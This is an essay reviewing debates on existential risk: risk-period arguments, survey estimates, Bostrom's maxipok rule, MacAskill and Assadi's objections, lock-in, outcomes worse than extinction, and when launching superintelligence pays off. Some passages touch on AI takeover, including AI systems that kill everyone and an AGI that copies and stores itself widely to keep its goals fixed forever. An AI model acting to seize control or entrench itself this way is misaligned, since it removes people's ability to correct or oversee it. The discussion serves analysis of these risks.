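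Technological maturity is one reason to expect a safer future. If most of the risk comes from new discoveries, that risk should end when there are no more dangerous discoveries to make. But people would still know how to make the old weapons. If these left a risk of only 0.01 per cent a year, that would be about 1 per cent per century, and the top row of the table would apply. For the danger to pass, maturity would also have to bring lasting defences against those weapons.

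Settling space could also reduce the danger. Thorstad accepts this for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century. Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligence able to take over the Earth, or from people who had released a deadly pathogen here and might carry it there. He does acknowledge Ćirković's 2019 point that a civilization spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading between its star systems. This is a good reason to expect safety eventually, but interstellar settlement would probably take many millennia, and by then the danger would have lasted too long for the table's larger values to apply.

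The hope for better institutions is more relevant to this century. Sagan thought that humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds this too vague. He calculates that uniting the world would make a large country care at most about 20 times more about existential risk, since several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people. This calculation underrates unity, because states also create danger by competing with each other. If they stopped being rivals, they would have no reason for a first strike, even if nobody cared more about future generations. But Thorstad is right that nobody has shown how such a change would happen.

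He considers the economic argument among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has two main doubts about Aschenbrenner's version. It ties risk to consumption, although the most worrying technologies are dangerous because of what they can do, and it assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their newer model answers the first objection, and it does tie risk directly to technology. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3* defends the older approach on the grounds that ideas do no direct damage until somebody uses them. This defense works for a bomb that needs a factory, but not for a recipe that anyone can follow at home. Neither reply addresses whether governments will spend enough on safety.

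Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of one entity able to manage every risk. He says the question is too large for his paper. That leaves a serious gap, because advanced AI might end the danger within decades. However, a single entity with that much control could also become a permanent tyranny.

An earlier version of the paper, Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), called the hypothesis "probably false". Even if that is right, prevention could be extremely valuable. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent for ever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v on average, or 160 times its value if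 the risk never falls. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the risk falls, so the result depends on having a real reason to give that possibility a 10 per cent chance rather than one in a million.

### Estimates of the total risk

In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He attributed about 10 percentage points of this to unaligned AI, 3 to engineered pandemics and 0.1 to climate change. At an Oxford conference in 2008, participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. The astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds in 2003, but his estimate was for the collapse of civilization, which people might survive.

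The Australian Treasury lecture also cites a survey in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, and between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a figure above 10 per cent. The AI Futures Project's 75 per cent is much higher, but it assumes that developers go at full speed.

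None of these figures directly measures the risk from trapdoors. Ord's total includes natural disasters, which don't depend on any discovery. Estimates for this century leave out later discoveries. Most importantly, the figures combine the chance of a dangerous discovery with the chance that people fail to cope with it. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that someone discovers a conditional trapdoor, and a 25 per cent chance that institutions then fail to change in time. The total risk is 10 per cent, the same as from a 10 per cent chance that someone discovers a strict trapdoor. Better institutions could remove all the risk from the conditional trapdoor, but they could not prevent catastrophe once someone had discovered the strict one.

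The estimates also don't separate step risk from state risk. Ten discoveries that each carry a 2 per cent risk give a total risk of about 18 per cent, and so does a century at 0.2 per cent a year. Ord's one in six is close to both, so people who agree on his figure can still disagree about whether slowing research down would make humanity safer.

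## Preventing the worst outcomes or pursuing the best

People who agree about the size of the danger can still disagree about whether to try making a catastrophe less likely or improving life for the people who will live if none comes. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed a rule for this choice called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

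### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom feared that people who want to help humanity drift towards "feel-good projects". Work on existential risk brings little of that satisfaction, because the goal is abstract and the risks don't yet make anyone suffer. He called maxipok a rule of thumb, since there are other moral aims, but he was willing to apply it in extreme cases. In one scenario, self-replicating machines that could destroy the biosphere will soon be easy to build, no defence exists, and one country refuses to accept controls. If persuasion failed, he wrote, other countries would have a responsibility to use force against that country, even if it had attacked nobody.

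Maxipok can lead to the opposite choice from the similar-sounding maximin, the rule to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Nobody can remove existential risk completely. For example, a bubble of decayed vacuum from a remote galaxy could reach the Earth at any moment. Every option therefore has extinction in the near future as its worst result, and someone following maximin would choose whatever made the remaining time most pleasant, which Bostrom describes as "partying as if there were no tomorrow".

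Maxipok avoids this because it considers how likely the catastrophe is. If one policy carries a 20 per cent risk and another 19 per cent, maxipok favours the second, while maximin treats them as equally bad unless life before the catastrophe would be better under one of them. But maxipok ignores how good the okay outcomes are, so a dull, unjust future counts the same as a wonderful one, provided the dull one isn't bad enough to be an existential catastrophe.

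### Weighing prevention against improvement

Belief in trapdoors seems to support maxipok. A society that survives with bad institutions can still reform them, but one that falls through a trapdoor loses every improvement it might have made later. According to this argument, people should therefore deal with the trapdoors now and leave the improvements to their descendants.

Let t be the chance of falling through a trapdoor and v the value of the future if humanity survives, and count the future after a trapdoor as worth nothing. Cutting t by an amount d is then worth dv. Making the surviving future better by a fraction g is worth (1 − t)gv, because the improvement achieves nothing if nobody survives to enjoy it. The two are worth the same when

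g = d/(1 − t).

Suppose people can cut t by one percentage point (d = 0.01). An improvement of 1.25 per cent would be worth as much if t is 0.2, but it would have to be 10 per cent if t is 0.9. Thorstad's point that later dangers reduce the value of the future doesn't change these figures, since v appears on both sides.

An improvement of 1.25 per cent is harder to achieve than it sounds, because it has to apply to the whole future. If humanity has 1,000 equally good centuries ahead of it, making one of them 10 per cent better improves the total by only 0.01 per cent. With t at 0.2, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 125 times as much as that improvement. If the same 10 per cent improvement lasted for all 1,000 centuries, it would be worth eight times as much as cutting the risk. Maxipok is therefore a good guide if people alive today can't make improvements that last.

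### A trapdoor that nobody can avoid

The formula favors prevention more strongly as t approaches 1, but the argument fails when t equals 1. If someone is certain to discover a strict trapdoor, nobody can lower t, so d is zero. Improving the surviving future is also worthless, because there won't be one. Every option has zero chance of an okay outcome, so maxipok ranks them equally.

If catastrophe were unavoidable, only the time before it would matter. If the discovery were 100 years away, delaying it by ten years would be worth about as much as making those 100 years 10 per cent better. Bostrom's party would then be sensible, as would anything that made it last longer.

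A trapdoor that is almost certain raises a similar problem. The value of t might be 0.9 because people are careless, in which case a modest effort could perhaps cut it by one percentage point, and it would take an improvement of 10 per cent to match that. Or t might be 0.9 because nearly every line of research leads to the same discovery. If the same effort then cut t by only a hundredth of a percentage point, an improvement of 0.1 per cent would match it. An argument that a trapdoor is nearly inevitable is therefore also a reason to think that work against it will achieve little.

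Someone who is 99 per cent confident that the trapdoor is unavoidable should still plan for the other 1 per cent if they care mainly about the long future, because their choices can affect that future only if the trapdoor is avoidable.

### Whether the future is all or nothing

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that people who care about the long-term future should reject maxipok. In their example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but it would permanently entrench more authoritarian rule and make every later period 5 per cent less valuable. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice because a 5 per cent loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

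They divide the effect of an action x into two parts:

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript b marks a baseline in which the person wastes their time or money. The left part is the benefit from lower risk, and the right part is the change in how good the surviving future is. For the world government, these are 0.01v and −0.05v, so forming it lowers expected value by 4 per cent of v.

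Maxipok would still be right if such cases hardly ever arose. MacAskill and Assadi think its defenders assume that the future will almost certainly have either very high value or close to none, whatever anyone does. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories". MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing Dichotomy and reject them all.

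The first is convergence, the idea that any society good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value might gradually improve until it achieved 90 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid arguments that could change his mind.

The convergence argument also has an economic version. Suppose each person's satisfaction is the sum of what they get from spending on themselves and what they get from spending on moral causes. If the first levels off while the second keeps rising steadily, very rich people will eventually spend almost all their extra money on moral causes. But they might have mistaken ideas about what is good and, for example, build endless temples to a favourite god. Some selfish desires don't level off either, such as the wish to own as much of the universe as possible.

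In an online discussion of the paper, one reader replied that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right should come to agree as they share what they know. This is plausible, but as the reader admitted, it doesn't work if one person simply wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, since no further information would settle their disagreement.

Another defence of Dichotomy is that there may be a limit to how good the world can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy, free people living in peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. Few of us would give up that world for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. If such a world is close to the limit, most civilizations that survive might get near that limit.

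The limit supports Dichotomy only if it is low enough for most surviving societies to approach, but high enough that the present world is still far below it. The argument also has a problem if the universe contains many other inhabited worlds, because the total value would then be so large that humanity could change it only slightly. A curve is almost straight over small changes, so someone who believed in the limit would make nearly the same choices as someone who didn't.

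The remaining defence is that the best use of resources might be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so that a future without it would be nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises much more slowly than the physical stimulus.

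MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they reject one argument for it, which is that almost all futures must be worthless because almost all possible arrangements of matter are. People can deliberately produce rare arrangements of matter, as General Motors does when it makes cars.

### Dividing the future between groups

Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, people may divide the resources among several uses. If groups with different values settle different stars, and the group that uses its stars best controls a quarter of the total, the future would have about a quarter of its possible value, which is not close to zero or the maximum. A small increase in that group's share would be a small but lasting improvement.

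The reader who gave the example of chickens and cows drew the opposite conclusion. If there were a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, so nearly all futures in which people reached the stars would be about equally good. The priority would then be to survive until then. Suppose each group has an independent 50 per cent chance of using its resources well. The share of resources used well would typically differ from one half by about 25 percentage points with four groups, but by only about half a point with 10,000.

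This is a good objection to the idea that luck will spread futures across the whole range, but it may still be possible to influence the average. If better education or fairer institutions before settlement raised every group's chance from 50 to 55 per cent, the future would be 10 per cent better however many groups there were. The reader may be right that the average would be hard to shift, but having many groups doesn't show that.

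### How long a lock-in could last

Maxipok could also be right, independently of Dichotomy, if the effects of everything except a catastrophe fade over time, as empires and religions have come and gone. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would support a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that a civilization descended from ours survives. Under that rule, preventing an AI takeover would lose its importance, because the AI systems would count as such a civilization even if they killed everyone.

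They also doubt that the effects of everything else will fade with time. They use "lock-in" for a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and think that some lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. It could happen, for example, through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. An AGI told to enforce a constitution could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places and check them against the original for any change in its goals. A human regime can't protect itself in this way against successors who want something different.

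Space settlement might also make an arrangement permanent. Stars are so far apart that a group might be able to defend its star system against a much richer attacker. If so, the original division of territory could last indefinitely. Events before AGI could matter too, since a dictator who holds power for ten years might use that time to secure another 20 and still be in charge when AGI arrives.

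The reader who made the point about many groups also doubted that even an AGI could preserve its values forever. The concepts in its instructions might change meaning as it learned more about the world, and occasional random behaviour might eventually give people a way out. A lock-in with a 1 per cent chance of ending each century has only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 1,000 centuries, so a permanent one would have to be extraordinarily reliable.

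But improving a lock-in can compete with prevention even if the lock-in isn't permanent. With a 1 per cent chance of ending each century, it would last about 100 centuries on average, a tenth of a future lasting 1,000 centuries. Making life under it 10 per cent better would therefore improve the whole future by about 1 per cent, close to the 1.25 per cent needed to match a one-point cut in risk when t is 0.2. MacAskill and Assadi don't calculate how likely lock-in is, but their argument holds even with considerable uncertainty about how long it would last.

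They suggest postponing irreversible decisions, for example by making major treaties expire unless governments renew them and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. They also want to keep any single country or company from dominating AGI. More generally, they would prioritise any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent.

### Replies in defence of maxipok

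The most important reply in the online discussion was that many lock-ins already count as existential catastrophes. One reader suspected that most lock-ins that move humanity away from the best outcomes would remove more than 90 per cent of the value it could otherwise have had. If so, they meet even the strict 90 per cent threshold that Greaves suggested, and anyone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

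How much this helps depends on how severe lock-ins usually are. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a lock-in that destroys 95 per cent of the future's value, and a 30 per cent chance of one that destroys 20 per cent. The expected losses are 9.5 and 6 per cent, so someone following maxipok would work on the larger loss but ignore more than a third of the total. Neither side has evidence about the real proportions. Calling every lasting loss an existential catastrophe would not help either, because maxipok would then be little more than advice to make the future as good as possible.

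The same reader pointed out that a rule of thumb should be judged by whether people who use it do better than people who use some other rule, since it can't be true or false. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stronger claim, that in the most important decisions any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. The world-government example shows how that claim could be false, but it doesn't show that people who set out to improve lock-ins would usually achieve more than people who set out to prevent catastrophes.

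Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Another reader thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision-making procedures to make permanent. This is a strong practical argument against choosing a lock-in, but a weaker one against postponing lock-in, since governments with opposed values can each prefer to leave a question open.

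On the other hand, a reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, objected that maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI development might make catastrophe less likely, or it might let less careful developers get there first. If a policy has a 60 per cent chance of cutting t by one point and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by one point, the expected cut is only 0.2 points. With t at 0.2, an improvement of 0.25 per cent would match that. But attempts to improve the distant future can also backfire, and it is usually even harder to tell whether they are working.

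### Outcomes worse than extinction

Survival could also be worse than extinction. In the comparison above, the future after a trapdoor has zero value, which is reasonable for extinction but far too high for a future full of suffering. Someone following maxipok would try to avoid such a future because it would count as an existential catastrophe, but they would treat it as no worse than extinction, which can lead them to the wrong choice.

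Suppose one policy gives an 80 per cent chance of a good future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Another gives an 85 per cent chance of a good future, a 14 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of a future of vast suffering. Maxipok favours the second policy because a good future is more likely. But if the future of suffering is more than five times as bad as the good one is good, the first policy has the higher expected value.

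A post by the LessWrong user philosophytorres (2017), *Could the Maxipok rule have catastrophic consequences?*, links to a paper arguing that success itself is dangerous, because a civilization that survives long enough will probably spread through space and divide into species with very different minds and technologies. These species might be able to attack one another in ways their victims could not understand, and the resulting wars could cause enormous suffering.

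One commenter on the post replied that most of these lives would probably be good and that pleasure would outweigh the suffering caused by war. Another thought that civilizations with many kinds of mind would have an advantage over uniform ones and be less inclined to attack strangers. These replies make the bleak prediction less convincing, but the problem for maxipok remains, since even a small chance of a sufficiently terrible future can change which policy is best.

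MacAskill and Assadi raise a related problem for anyone who thinks there is a limit to how good the world can be. A similar limit to how bad it can be is hard to believe in, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. They estimate that humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If a happy society in one of them is close to the best possible, then filling all of them with suffering could be more than 10^22 times as bad as that society is good. On this view, even a minuscule chance of that outcome would make survival worse in expectation than extinction.

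They present this as an objection to using the limit to defend maxipok, rather than as a case for extinction. Someone who took the danger seriously could also work to prevent the worst futures directly, which would leave the good ones possible.

A reader of their paper doubted that the future would contain many lives of this kind, since people who found life unbearable could end it. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. But farmed animals have no such choice, and the owner of a conscious computer program might not give it one.

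### The case for accepting the danger

Some writers think people worried about extinction give too little weight to the benefits of dangerous technologies. In Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds*, Ian Nieves (2026) argues that progress inevitably produces inventions that bring huge benefits along with a high risk of extinction, and that people should take the benefits. He credits nuclear weapons with preventing another world war and so enabling much of the prosperity since 1945. He thinks abolishing them would invite a conventional war that might kill more than 90 million people.

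Nieves may be right that nuclear weapons have helped keep the peace, but his figures don't show that this benefit outweighed the risk. Suppose that without them there would be a war of that size every 50 years, killing an average of 1.8 million people a year. He says a nuclear war could kill billions. If it killed two billion, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would mean about as many deaths on average as the conventional wars, and a risk of 1 per cent would mean ten times as many. We can barely tell from the record since 1949 which of those two risks is closer to the truth.

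Nieves makes a similar argument for artificial superintelligence. He expects AI to cure diseases that have defeated human researchers, and cites a trial in which a Microsoft system diagnosed 85 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 20 per cent for doctors. He claims that the death toll from abandoning superintelligence "could quickly top a billion". About 170,000 people die each day, so it takes about 16 years for a billion people to die from all causes. The claim is plausible only if superintelligence would soon prevent most deaths from every cause, including old age.

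Bostrom, who invented maxipok, makes a more careful version of this case in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He supposes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that with superintelligence they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases their life expectancy as long as

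(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. It may still be better to wait than to launch at once, because waiting could make the launch safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent. If safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about nine years. If research halves the risk each year, the best delay is about four years, because most of the risk is soon gone. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, people should launch immediately, since more of them would die while waiting than the extra safety would save.

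### Where facts run out

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but including them greatly lowers the acceptable risk. Gaining 1,360 years for each of 8.2 billion people comes to about 10^13 years of life. If humanity without superintelligence would continue at ten billion people for a billion years, that is 10^19 years of life. If all those years count equally, the highest risk worth taking for the sake of people alive today falls from 97 per cent to about one in a million.

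Two people could accept every factual assumption in this calculation and still disagree completely about what to do, if they disagree about whether it matters morally that future people exist. On a similar question, Nieves writes that he would not have sacrificed his cousin, who died of sickle cell anaemia, to prevent a disaster that AI might one day cause.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for setting future generations aside, and for measuring only how long and how well people would live instead of asking what they want. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He doesn't cite a survey, though one would be easy to carry out. He also claims that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A survey couldn't establish this, because it concerns who has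 the right to decide. Bostrom has replied to critics that he wouldn't defend his paper's perspective as the whole of morality, only as one part of it.

Other disagreements are about facts that nobody can yet settle, such as whether an AGI could hold a constitution fixed for thousands of years, how far safety work can reduce t, and whether abolishing nuclear weapons would lead to another world war. Dichotomy involves both a question of fact, whether surviving societies tend to become alike, and a question of value, whether there is a limit to how good the world can be. How much happiness it would take to make up for extreme suffering is also a question of value, and people who disagree about it may never agree on whether a risky future is worth having.

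Even if people settled the question of value, the risk they should accept would still depend heavily on the facts. Suppose they agreed to count future people equally, and believed that other dangers had a 50 per cent chance of ending humanity if nobody built superintelligence. If a successful superintelligence would remove those dangers, they could accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction from building it. If the other dangers came to only 1 per cent, they should accept no more than about 1 per cent.
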